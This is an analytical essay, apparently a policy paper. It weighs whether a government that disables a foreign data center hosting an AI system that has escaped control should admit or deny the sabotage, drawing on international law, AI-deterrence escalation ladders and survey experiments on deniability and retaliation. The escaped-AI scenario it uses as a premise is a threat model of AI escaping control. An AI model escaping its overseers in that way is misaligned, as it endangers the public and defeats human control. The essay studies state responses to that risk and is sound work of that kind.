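Nicaragua brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over covert support for rebels and the secret mining of Nicaraguan harbors. In 1986, the court held that under customary law, self-defense can be lawful even if the state does not report it to the UN Security Council. However, the court treated a missing report as possible evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense, and found that American conduct was hard to reconcile with the American claim. A hidden takedown would therefore be harder to defend later, although the lack of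 a report would not by itself make it unlawful.

A would also have to show that it was defending against an armed attack. Many governments accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a powerful model in a data center is far from an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that other states can regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. They were responding to Rehman and colleagues, who had called the threat itself "unilateral and coercive". Their argument is plausible as a description of how a frightened government might think, but applying it legally to a research project would require a much broader definition of armed attack than most governments have accepted.

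Necessity fits an escaped AI system better, because it does not require B to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, A can plead necessity only if the takedown was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. The takedown must not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the international community, and A cannot plead necessity if it helped create the danger. If B could have switched the system off in time, A should have asked it to, so A needs a record of the request or good evidence that asking would have been pointless.

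The Commission's commentary gives an example of such an open act. In 1967, the Liberian-flagged oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the English coast, outside British territorial waters, and began to leak crude oil. After other attempts to contain the spill failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. The British government offered no formal legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No other government protested. However, the target was a wreck at sea, not a working facility inside another country.

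The articles do not require a government pleading necessity to notify anyone in advance, so A could act silently and plead necessity only if someone exposed what it had done. By then the plea would look like an afterthought, and other governments would have to judge it without the evidence of danger that A could have published at the time. The articles leave open whether a state that pleads necessity must pay for the damage. Compensation might do more to calm B than any legal argument, but A could hardly offer it without admitting that it owed some.

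Those who favor silence can answer that if A announces what it did and other governments reject its reasons, A has admitted an unlawful act and given B grounds for countermeasures of its own. Silence avoids this risk, and A's allies don't have to approve or condemn an act that nobody has admitted.

Wildeford and Delaney write that most governments now see training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these views to change as governments come to understand the danger, which would make sabotage easier to justify at home and abroad. If they are right, acting openly will become easier over time. A government that acts soon would have to justify itself under present norms, and would probably do best to present evidence of an emergency that other countries could see threatened them too.

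### Deterring the next project

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments spell out in advance how they would respond to a threatening AI project. Its authors arrange the possible responses on a ladder:

1. Espionage
2. Covert sabotage
3. Overt cyberattacks
4. Armed strikes on data centers
5. Wider hostilities that threaten other assets

Some proponents of acting openly argue that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If both sides understand the escalation ladder, they say, the country attacked is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war.

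This is an argument for publicizing a threat, which differs from acknowledging an act. A could declare that it will disable any data center hosting an AI system that has escaped control, and then say nothing when it does so. The paper places covert sabotage on a lower rung than overt attacks, which clearly implies that a government won't announce everything it does. But publishing the policy makes secrecy harder to keep, because B will suspect A as soon as such a data center goes offline, and the attack could easily become covert in name only.

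The order of the ladder's rungs is weak evidence that publicity is dangerous in itself, because the attacks in the MIRI essay's ladder become larger and more broadly damaging as they become more overt. The essay says that overt attacks with conventional weapons risk serious diplomatic and military consequences, and Delaney likewise ranks unattributed sabotage as less severe than missile strikes. Both compare a small hidden attack with a large visible one, whereas A is choosing what to say about a single attack.

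Hendrycks and Khoja write that the ladder has another use if talks fail, because early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney adds that starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage would leave time to negotiate before a war began. For either to work, the rival has to recognize the sabotage and understand what prompted it. If B's engineers conclude that the cooling system failed on its own, they will install a better one and continue the project.

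Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence depends on attribution. A developer who expects someone to sabotage a dangerous project has less reason to start one, whoever the saboteur is. This works if the developer sees a pattern, such as projects failing whenever they reach a certain stage. B cannot tell from a single unexplained outage which of its activities the attacker objected to. One of the MIRI essay's conditions for deterrence is that a government can communicate its red line clearly, and a single unacknowledged attack does this badly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that red lines cannot be arbitrarily vague, but think that some ambiguity is useful and that continuing talks can reduce it.

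Governments sometimes claim cyber operations that they could have left anonymous. *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski, 2018) argues that states are most likely to take credit when they want to coerce an opponent, and that they tend to do so privately. Politically motivated hackers outside government are more inclined to claim attacks publicly, because they want to display their skills, influence opinion and attract recruits. The paper's case narratives show that this explanation is plausible, but not how often states behave this way.

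If they are right, A has a good reason to identify itself to B but not necessarily to everyone else. The deterrent case for a public announcement depends on third countries. A government planning a similar project might learn a lot from a public explanation of why A acted, but it wouldn't see a confidential message to B. Advocates of quiet action can answer that A could warn those governments privately too, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

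B can also publicize threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They describe an option that goes further, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage of its AI projects in the AI race. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a world of mutual sabotage without agreed limits. Delaney expects that such a public commitment would make China more afraid to attack.

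If the commitment fails to deter A, however, an announcement is A's worst option. B's leaders would have to carry out a disproportionate threat or publicly abandon it, and they would face audience costs that A's silence might have spared them. The case for openness is weakest against a government that has publicly promised to retaliate. A would have to know about such promises before choosing what to say, and it could not count on B privately intending a milder response than it had threatened.

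In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes was less concerned about cyber operations. He wrote that cyberattacks to sabotage artificial general intelligence "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to Wilkins. This assessment concerns cyberattacks as a method, which A could use openly or secretly. The report also recommends that Washington create diplomatic channels with China specifically for AI. Either government could use them to explain its red lines before a crisis without making a public threat that it might later have to carry out.

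Mazarr proposes that the United States and China publicize a promise instead of a threat, by formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to give public assurances about its policy. Because he doubts that promises alone would create enough trust, he wants the United States to be able to withstand an attack and retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. If A carried out a takedown after making such a promise, it would also be breaking its word, so A would have more reason to hide the attack and B would have more to gain from exposing it.

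## Whether a denial lowers the demand for retaliation

Even after B's citizens learn that somebody sabotaged the data center and that the evidence points to A, A can still deny responsibility. Carson's theory predicts that a denial will lower the demand for retaliation somewhat, even if few people believe it. But a denial could just as easily raise that demand, because people might resent an attacker more if it also lies to them.

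Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments. Each participant reads a short news story about an attack, which is the same for everyone except that it says, at random, either that the accused government admitted the attack or that it denied it. If one group wants harsher retaliation than the other, by more than chance would explain, the denial must be the reason. The answers measure what the public wants, which is only one of the pressures on B's leaders.

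### How sure the public has to be

A denial that works by creating doubt can help A only if doubt makes people less willing to retaliate. Hedgecock and Sukin, who later ran the study of military cadets, examined this in *Responding to uncertainty* (2023). Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the public reacts to the means of an attack, so that a cyberattack provokes less than a bomb, or to the damage it does. Hedgecock and Sukin varied both, along with the certainty and timing of attribution, which they together call covertness. People strongly supported retaliation whatever the scale of the damage, and covertness affected their support most.

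The accused government in that experiment made no statement, and people had only a brief announcement from their own government to judge by. The result is therefore better evidence of how statements by B's leaders affect their citizens than of how A's statements do.

Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler studied how certain intelligence agencies must be about who carried out a cyberattack before the public supports retaliation. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which course they preferred. The scenarios differed in the suspected country, the agencies' certainty, the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. For example, agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent certain that it was Britain in the other. The researchers put the threshold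 for public support at about 60 percent certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024).

The threshold depended on which country was suspected. At 50 percent certainty, people leaned more toward retaliating against China than against Britain, and Republicans distinguished between rivals and allies more sharply than Democrats did. If A is already B's rival, its denial also has to overcome this suspicion.

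Suppose B's intelligence service is 65 percent sure that A disabled the data center. A denial that makes the case look slightly weaker could bring that figure below the threshold. If the service is 95 percent sure, the denial would have to lower its confidence by more than a third. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages in the experiment described what the intelligence agencies believed, whereas a denial affects what citizens believe.

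### An explosion in Poland

Pischedda and Cheon (2023) tested the effect of an explicit denial in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*. In May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, they surveyed 854 US residents about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. Everyone read that President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident. Some people then read that Russia claimed responsibility, and others that Russia denied responsibility.

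The researchers asked about two American responses, an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine and a war against Russian forces there. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups for either, so any gap could easily have been due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that denials prevent escalation, though it does not rule out an effect.

However, people who read the denial were less willing to meet Putin's demand to stop the weapons deliveries. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that an attack nobody will admit to can make the attacker seem afraid to do anything riskier. A target may also doubt that the attacks will end if it complies, since an attacker that lies about what it has done may also lie about stopping. O'Rourke had earlier made the first point about covert signals in general.

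How much this drawback matters to A depends on the purpose of the takedown. If A only wants to stop one AI system, it may not need B to concede anything afterward. If A wants B to abandon a whole line of research, a denial could make B more stubborn without making retaliation any less likely.

### Attacks on American tankers

*Denying the Obvious* (2024), an article in the journal *International Organization*, reports a very different result. It uses experiments to test whether denial still helps when an attack is only nominally covert, so all participants received evidence of who was responsible. Historical cases were less suitable because governments are most likely to deny an attack when they expect the denial to work, which would make denials look more effective than they are.

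In the main experiment, in September 2022, 954 Americans read that naval vessels had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. Independent observers said the attacking ships looked Iranian. Depending on the version, the Iranian foreign minister then claimed responsibility or denied any involvement. Both versions ended with a note that the United States had a large naval base in the region but might or might not respond.

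People rated their support for four responses: condemning Iran publicly, imposing economic sanctions, conducting airstrikes, and declaring war and invading. The researchers combined the ratings into a single score from 0 to 100, which the denial lowered by nearly 14 points. Support fell for every response, but it fell most for the ones A would most want to avoid, by 22 percent for airstrikes and 19 percent for war.

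The researchers chose Iran as a hard test because Americans tend to distrust it. When they gave another 477 people the same story with Qatar as the attacker, the denial's effect was about 50 percent larger. Qatar has friendlier relations with the United States, so its denial was probably easier to believe.

Readers may have had good reason to doubt that Iran was responsible, since the "independent observers" might have been mistaken. In July 2023, the researchers therefore gave 492 people a version with much stronger evidence against Iran. In this version, sailors on the tankers and on other ships identified the attackers, and the US government released satellite images showing that the attacking vessels came from Iran. Intelligence from other governments and reports by independent journalists indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack.

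When the evidence was overwhelming, the effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size, or under 3.5 points. This fell short of the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance, though it would have met a looser one. Of the four responses, only condemnation and sanctions showed a statistically significant drop in support, so the denial had no clear effect on support for airstrikes or war.

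### Doubt, reputation and insult

The tanker researchers proposed three reasons why even an implausible denial might calm people. The simplest is doubt. Some people distrust their own government and news media enough to discount the evidence. Others seize on the denial because they dislike war or like the accused country. Anyone unsure of the culprit may also worry about attacking the wrong country.

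The second mechanism is reputation, the international counterpart of the face-saving in Carson's theory. The researchers compare the target to a professor who bans outside reading in class. If a student glances at a phone, the professor can ignore it, because everyone can suppose the professor didn't notice. The professor has no such excuse if a student holds up a newspaper. An attacker that denies responsibility gives the target a similar excuse, and it also avoids openly daring the target to respond, which would make the target lose standing if it declined.

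People may want revenge because an attack humiliates them, even if they don't expect restraint to invite further attacks. An attacker that bothers to deny its role may seem less eager to humiliate them. The researchers argue that even a transparent lie need not be insulting, because people shrewd enough to see through it will usually understand that it serves another purpose.

To measure these mechanisms, the researchers asked people whether they thought the accused country was responsible, what would happen to American credibility and deterrence if the United States did nothing, and how insulted they felt. They then used mediation analysis, which roughly means estimating how much the denial changed, for example, people's certainty about the culprit, and then how strongly that certainty was associated with wanting to escalate. Researchers combine the two results to estimate how much of the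 denial's effect came from doubt about who was responsible.

| Version of the story | People | Effect of the denial on the 0–100 score | Share through doubt | Share through reputation | Share through insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, limited evidence | 954 | Nearly 14 points lower | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| Qatar, limited evidence | 477 | About 50% larger than for Iran | 60% | 23% | Smaller, but detectable |
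| Iran, overwhelming evidence | 492 | Under a quarter as large, and not clearly different from zero | Detectable | Detectable | None detectable |

In the main experiment, these shares correspond to about 4.5 points for doubt, 3 for reputation and 1.4 for insult. The researchers calculated each share separately, and the mechanisms can overlap, so part of the effect may be counted in more than one figure.

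They are also less certain than the 14-point effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the denial but could not randomly assign doubt. A person who hates the idea of war might decide for that reason that the evidence against Iran is weak. Doubt and reluctance to fight would then be correlated, even though doubt had not caused the reluctance.

A denial might also provoke people. In the version with overwhelming evidence, the researchers estimated that, apart from the restraining effect of doubt, the denial otherwise made people slightly more eager to escalate. The estimate was too uncertain to rely on, but it would fit with people resenting the lie when they are sure of the culprit, and that would be worth testing directly.

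Because doubt matters, the findings may not fully extend to B's leaders, who see the intelligence and may have no doubt. The tanker researchers acknowledge this but conclude that denials should calm leaders too, because they expect reputation and insult to affect leaders at least as strongly as the public. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. Reputation and insult together accounted for about a third of the effect in the main experiment, and insult was no longer a factor in the version with overwhelming evidence, which is closest to what leaders would know.

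Ordinary citizens of B may also have less doubt than foreigners who read the same news. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, told 402 American adults about a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties. Intelligence and media reports pointed to a made-up group called the Sons of Freedom. The study varied whether the attack struck the reader's own country or a foreign one, and whether the group claimed it.

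When nobody claimed the attack, 51 percent of people whose own country was attacked were at least somewhat confident that the group was responsible, compared with 34 percent of those reading about another country. The gap disappeared when the group claimed the attack. In the attacked country, 33 percent of people named anger as their main feeling, compared with 20 percent of the others, and the researchers estimated that anger explained about a quarter of the difference in confidence. They argue that anger makes people feel certain and want someone to blame, so angry people can be confident about who is responsible even when evidence is missing.

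A's silence or denial may therefore create more doubt in other countries than in B. That would still help A if B needs allies to join sanctions or approve an armed response. But it could leave B's citizens convinced of A's guilt and frustrated that other governments remain unconvinced.

### More frequent but milder escalation

Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks lead to escalation more often, but that the escalation is milder. They don't accept that deniability must either prevent escalation or provoke it.

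Their reasoning starts from a ladder of possible responses, ordered by severity. A deniable attack usually sits on a low rung, where climbing a step or two is fairly safe. Near the top, governments hesitate to climb because another step could be disastrous. Responding on the same rung as a deniable attack may not deter anyone, because an attacker that sponsors an armed group loses little if the target hits only the group. A target may therefore escalate by one rung after a deniable attack and still respond less harshly than it would in a restrained answer to an open armed attack.

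The cadets' answers fit this description. They escalated far more often after a cyberattack than after an armed one, but fewer of them chose the harshest response. They also escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5 percent of cases) than after attacks by the Iranian army (13.5 percent). Many cadets mentioned proportion in their written explanations. Several who wanted to strike the insurgents said that doing so would discourage further attacks without starting a larger war with the sponsor.

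Cadets who read about a cyberattack also had more ways to escalate, though the comparison with random choices showed that this did not explain the whole gap. But that comparison does not rule out the possibility that some cadets preferred the same response whatever the attack. Suppose a cadet thinks the right response to any attack is an armed strike on the group that carried it out. In the study, that response counts as escalation after a cyberattack but as a response in kind after an armed attack. If enough cadets thought this way, cyberattacks would appear to cause far more escalation even if deniability influenced no one.

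The cadets partly matched their response to the type of attack. Those who read about a cyberattack were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber response than those who read about an armed one, but a third of them chose armed force. The share wanting some kind of military response, whether cyber or armed, was only about 6 points higher after a cyberattack, a difference that chance could explain. More frequent escalation in this study therefore means that more of the cadets' choices counted as a step up, not that many more cadets wanted to hit back.

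The finding about milder responses is more useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid armed strikes. A cyberattack reduced the preference for an armed attack on a state by about 8 points, and the use of an Iranian-sponsored group reduced it by about 21 points. Sukin and Hedgecock checked other ways of scoring severity and traced the milder responses mainly to a preference for responding in kind. This suggests that A's choice of method could matter a good deal, whatever A says about it.

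A may not get the larger of the two reductions if its own cyber unit disables the data center, because B would have nobody else to retaliate against. The cadets had an armed group to punish in place of Iran, and most of those who read about insurgents with no named sponsor chose to retaliate against the insurgents. Sukin and Hedgecock cite experiments by Scott Williamson with a similar result. People blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but they wanted just as much force against the proxy.

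### Why the results differ

The cadet study and the tanker experiments contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The tanker experiments measured how much retaliation people wanted after an admission or a denial. Sukin and Hedgecock's cadet study, whose scenario included neither, measured whether a response went further than the attack that prompted it. A denial could lower support for airstrikes even while deniable methods still led to many small escalations.

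The tanker and Poland experiments conflict more directly, because both compared a claim with a denial. Sample size probably does not explain the conflict, since the Poland survey had almost as many participants as the main tanker experiment. It had a fair chance of detecting a similarly large effect, though it could easily have missed one as small as the effect in the version with overwhelming evidence.

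Differences in evidence do not explain the Poland result well, although the tanker experiments show that a denial has much less effect when the proof is strong. Readers in the Poland case learned that the explosion might have been an accident, which made a Russian denial more plausible than an Iranian one. If denials worked only by creating doubt, this one should have made a large difference.

The attacker's strength may be more important. The tanker researchers chose countries much weaker than the United States and warned that a denial might matter less if the attacker were stronger. If most Americans would reject war with a nuclear-armed Russia whatever it admitted, a denial could not reduce support for war by much. The studies also measured different responses. Pischedda and Cheon asked only about an airstrike and a war, while the tanker score also included condemnation and sanctions.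 That difference cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because Iran's denial in the main experiment reduced support for airstrikes and war as well.

Putin's warning may be another reason. Readers already knew that Russia had publicly threatened consequences, so they may have seen the explosion as Russia carrying out its threat, whatever Moscow said afterward. Iran made no such threat in the tanker story. If this explanation is right, there is a problem with the policy, discussed in the case for openness, of A publishing its red lines in advance and then staying silent about enforcing them, because the earlier announcement could make a later denial ineffective.

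Anger is a less likely explanation. Pischedda and colleagues would predict that people are quicker to blame a suspect when their own country is the victim. The tankers were American and the base was in Poland, so American readers should have resisted the denial more in the tanker story than in the base story, but they resisted it less.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. The tanker and Poland experiments differed in the attacker, the victim, the evidence, the prior threat and the questions, and a researcher would have to change these one at a time to find out which mattered. Until then, the tanker experiments are somewhat better evidence on whether a denial can reduce the demand for retaliation, because the researchers found a clear effect with both Iran and Qatar. The Poland experiment is a good reason not to count on that effect, particularly in a confrontation between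 nuclear powers.

### What changes when nobody dies

Most of these stories involved deaths, explosions or sinking ships, whereas a takedown might kill no one. Research comparing cyberattacks with physical ones offers some help with this difference, but it did not cover denials.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel realistic television news reports of an attack on a railway. The attacker was unidentified and used either cyber or conventional means. In the deadly versions, a train derailment killed seven passengers. In the others, the attacker stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards.

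Cyberattacks that killed people produced about as much support for retaliation as deadly conventional attacks. Support was lowest after the cyberattack that only stole money, about 0.4 points lower on a six-point scale than after the deadly conventional attack. The theft is the closest match to a cyber takedown that kills no one, which suggests that B's citizens would demand somewhat less retaliation after a takedown than after a bombing. But the difference was modest and came mainly from the British and Israeli participants. The Americans wanted about the same retaliation in every version, which is a reason for caution about all the experiments that surveyed only Americans.

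In the same study, a comparison group that saw no news report unexpectedly wanted as much retaliation as the people who had watched a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that those who saw no report had been imagining an attack with many casualties. If B's citizens hear only that a foreign power has attacked the country's infrastructure, they may likewise assume something worse than a disabled data center. But B's government could correct this by describing the damage, even if A admits nothing.

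Economic losses can also make people angry enough to want a severe response. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans to judge cyberattacks with randomly combined features. People generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack but became willing to go further as damage and deaths increased. They also favored harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers.

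Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* reports that people in this experiment thought billions of dollars in economic damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. A long outage at a large data center could plausibly cause that much damage if hospitals, banks and shops depended on it, so A cannot assume that an attack will seem minor because it kills no one.

This finding is hard to reconcile with *Responding to uncertainty*, in which the scale of an attack made no difference. The railway experiment supports Leal and Musgrave, at least outside the United States. A would be unwise to rely on either answer, but limiting the damage seems more likely to help than to hurt.

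Americans' reaction to a real cyberattack that killed nobody supports the idea that the public can be restrained. In December 2020, American companies and government agencies discovered that hackers had stolen information from them through software made by SolarWinds. US officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that in a poll of about 2,500 Americans, 42 percent wanted a cyber or physical attack in response, 42 percent preferred sanctions, 9 percent a public denunciation and 6 percent no response. More than two-thirds wanted an offensive response when the pollsters instead described a hypothetical physical attack, sponsored by Russia, to steal large amounts of personal data.

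The poll cannot show whether Russia's denial affected support for retaliation, because no respondents read a version in which Russia confessed. President Trump had also played down the hack, and only 48 percent of respondents had seen some or a lot of news about it. Of those who had, 39 percent favored a cyber response, compared with 27 percent of the others. In addition, SolarWinds was mostly espionage. Customers who cannot reach their bank because a data center is down would notice the attack much sooner than they would notice stolen files.

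### Applying the experiments outside the United States

The experiments on denial surveyed only Americans, while the host state in a takedown could be almost anywhere. The tanker researchers tested whether hawkishness, national chauvinism, or trust in other countries, the news or government changed the effect of a denial on support for escalation. Only 3 of the 15 tests across the three experiments showed a clear difference, and no trait mattered consistently. This makes it more plausible that people elsewhere would react similarly, but the evidence is indirect.

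Relative power is a bigger obstacle to applying the American results here. American readers were considering retaliation by the world's strongest military against much weaker countries. If A is a superpower and B is a small country that hosts foreign data centers, B's citizens may think an armed response hopeless even if A boasts about the attack. A denial would then prevent few armed strikes, because few people would have wanted one. It might still reduce support for protests, sanctions or a cyber reprisal. Public opinion also matters less if B's government does not have to win elections.

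A's method of attack would affect which tanker result applies better. A missile leaves debris and radar tracks, and other governments may have watched it fly, so B could probably gather evidence as strong as that in the version where Iran's denial had little effect. Evidence about a cyberattack is harder for laypeople to judge and easier to dispute. The tanker researchers expect denials to become more effective as cyberattacks, political polarization and AI-generated fake evidence make it harder to know what to believe. The same conditions could make it harder for an innocent government to clear its name.

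Most of the choices open to A remain untested. The tanker researchers compared only a complete denial with an open admission. They expect silence, partial denials and refusals to confirm or deny to have a weaker effect, since people may take these as signs of guilt. If they are right, A would have to lie outright to get the full benefit.

Such an experiment also cannot easily show how the public would react to a private admission or an apparent accident, since the public would not know there was anything to react to. The experiments did not follow people over time, either. Participants read about an attack and a denial in the same minute, while B's citizens might hear the denial on the first day and see proof that it was false a month later.

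The admissions that researchers used for comparison were also bare. Iran claimed responsibility for sinking the tankers without giving a reason or saying that the attack was over, whereas the case for openness is that A should do both. Such an announcement might provoke less anger than Iran's did. There is some reason for doubt, since Inkstick Media's account of Leal and Musgrave's findings says that the motive behind an attack mattered less to people than the attack itself. But protecting B's own citizens from an escaped AI system is an unusual motive for a cyberattack, and it might persuade people if B's experts confirmed the danger. Researchers could test this by giving people four versions of the same takedown story, in which A denies the attack, says nothing, admits it without explanation, or admits it with evidence of the danger and a promise to stop.

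## How far public anger binds a government

Even if most of B's citizens want retaliation, B's leaders can refuse and accept the political damage. The case for silence assumes that leaders who face public anger often find this damage too great to accept. Political scientists first tried to measure the damage in crises where a government had made a threat, which B's government may not have done.

### The price of an empty threat

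*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gives the standard account. It models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will quit first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the higher the audience costs of backing down.

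Suppose a leader expects to lose 70 units from a war and 40 from giving up a disputed territory. If each day of public confrontation adds 5 in audience costs, the leader would lose 65 by backing down on the fifth day and 75 on the seventh. From then on, the leader would rather fight. A rival who realizes this in time does best to give way, but if both leaders pass that point before either recognizes it, they go to war. Leaders who never meant to fight will usually back down early, while audience costs are low, so staying in gives a rival some evidence that a leader is willing to fight. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

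Michael Tomz tested whether voters mind when a leader fails to carry out a threat, in a survey experiment with 1,127 Americans published in 2007. They all read about a country that sent its military to take over a neighbor. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back by force, then did nothing when the invasion continued. In the first version, 33 percent disapproved of the president, compared with 49 percent in the second. Tomz took the 16-point difference as the audience cost of not carrying out the threat.

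Neither the model nor the experiment describes B's situation just after a takedown. If B's leaders have never threatened anyone over data centers, they can hold back without breaking their word, so they will face no audience costs in the strict sense. They would be more like the president who stayed out as promised, whom a third of the participants still disapproved of. Tomz subtracted that third to isolate the effect of the bluff, but it is the kind of disapproval B's leaders have to worry about. It might well have been larger if the invaders had attacked the United States.

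### Did real publics punish bluffs?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders who were punished simply for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through, which would have been the best evidence for Fearon's argument.

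One reason is that leaders seldom commit themselves to a specific response. They warn of "grave consequences" without naming the consequences or the date, so they can still back down. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a government to fight when it had not already been willing to. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums almost always meant them. Leaders who want to back out of a threat can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott or a larger defense budget has already answered it.

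Leaders can also say that the facts have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it MiG fighters after all. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president pointed to new information. After an unattributed takedown, B's leaders could say that the investigation had become less certain, but they could hardly say this once A had announced that it was responsible.

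The second reason is that people care more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether it matches what the leader said. In 1956, Britain and France issued an ultimatum to Egypt over the Suez Canal and sent troops, but withdrew under American pressure. Snyder and Borghard count Suez as a case in which the public did not punish a democratic leader for backing down, although Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned within weeks, citing his health. They suspect that surveys like Tomz's exaggerate audience costs by drawing attention to the broken promise in a way that ordinary news coverage may not. They also doubt that authoritarian rivals understand a democracy's domestic politics well enough for audience costs to impress them.

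All this suggests that B's leaders would have more freedom to choose their response than Fearon's model implies. But Snyder and Borghard also find that publics care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark about chicken, the game in which two drivers race toward each other, that someone who turns down a public invitation to play has already played and lost. An announced takedown resembles such an invitation, so B's citizens may judge their leaders by how they respond, even though the leaders did not seek the contest.

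During Britain's 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British public was furious as soon as it heard of the French advance, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be flexible. Salisbury only later published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, signalling to the French that he could not compromise. Scholars had cited the episode as an example of audience costs, but Snyder and Borghard point out that the public was angry before Salisbury committed himself.

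### Anger without a threat

Researchers call it provocation when an attack or a threat makes its target more determined instead of less. In *Coercion and Provocation* (2021), Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong experimental evidence of provocation and weaker evidence that it arises from honor, vengeance and concern for reputation. Peace Science Digest's summary of the research, *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* (2022), says acts are most likely to provoke when the target sees them as public, disrespectful or intentional.

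An apparent accident at the data center has none of these features. An unattributed attack is plainly intentional, and an announcement makes it public. It may also be disrespectful, depending partly on what A says, since a boast would sound more disrespectful than an apology to the customers who lost service.

*On Provocation*, an article about the origins of the Franco-Prussian War, distinguishes personal, performative and popular outrage. B's president may be angry, may act angry because the occasion demands it, or may face an angry crowd, and each kind can strengthen the others. In July 1870, the French ambassador asked the king of Prussia for a promise about the Spanish throne, and the king politely declined. The Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, shortened the report of their meeting to make it read like a snub, and gave it to the newspapers. Crowds in Paris called for war, and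 France declared it within a week, though nobody had been hurt. Publication turned a diplomatic disappointment into an insult, but it did not cause the war alone, because the French government had its own reasons for wanting a confrontation.

The main evidence on provocation outside democracies comes from China. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined two survey experiments with a quasi-experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control took the place of random assignment. In the experimental part, some Chinese internet users read reminders that the United States had flown B-52 bombers through China's declared air zone in the East China Sea and had ignored warnings against close reconnaissance flights. Those who read the reminders became more disapproving of the Chinese government.

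The researchers were also running a survey when American warships sailed through disputed waters in the South China Sea on October 27, 2015, and January 30, 2016, so they could compare responses from before and after each patrol. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) reported that approval of the Chinese government dipped both times, even though the government had not broken any specific threat to respond to the patrols. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that such incidents increase the pressure on leaders to respond, instead of automatically rallying people around them.

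The patrols caused no damage, so a takedown might anger people more. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the patrols from the effect of how people heard about them. Chinese state media denounced the patrols as provocative, and a government that controls its press could have covered them more quietly. More importantly for B, China's ships and aircraft did not use force against the patrols, even though the leaders' restraint lowered their approval.

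After the first patrol, by the destroyer USS *Lassen*, some Chinese internet users mocked their government's response as too mild, according to ChinaFile's *‘Stop Boasting and Fight’*. They scorned the gap between Beijing's earlier language and its behavior, which looks like an audience cost. Because China has been asserting its claims for years, pressure from the provocation is hard to separate from pressure created by the government's own words.

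An experiment in Pakistan comes closer to separating them. *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* (2021) surveyed 1,823 people in the province of Punjab about how their leaders should answer a provocation. People gave more support to leaders who escalated than to leaders who de-escalated, even when the leader had made no earlier threat. Leaders who de-escalated lost less support if they stressed the dangers of conflict, but they still had less than they would have won by escalating. People also supported escalation more when a military leader ordered it than when a civilian did. Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons, so fear of a catastrophe does not necessarily remove public pressure to escalate.

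### Governments that can turn protest on and off

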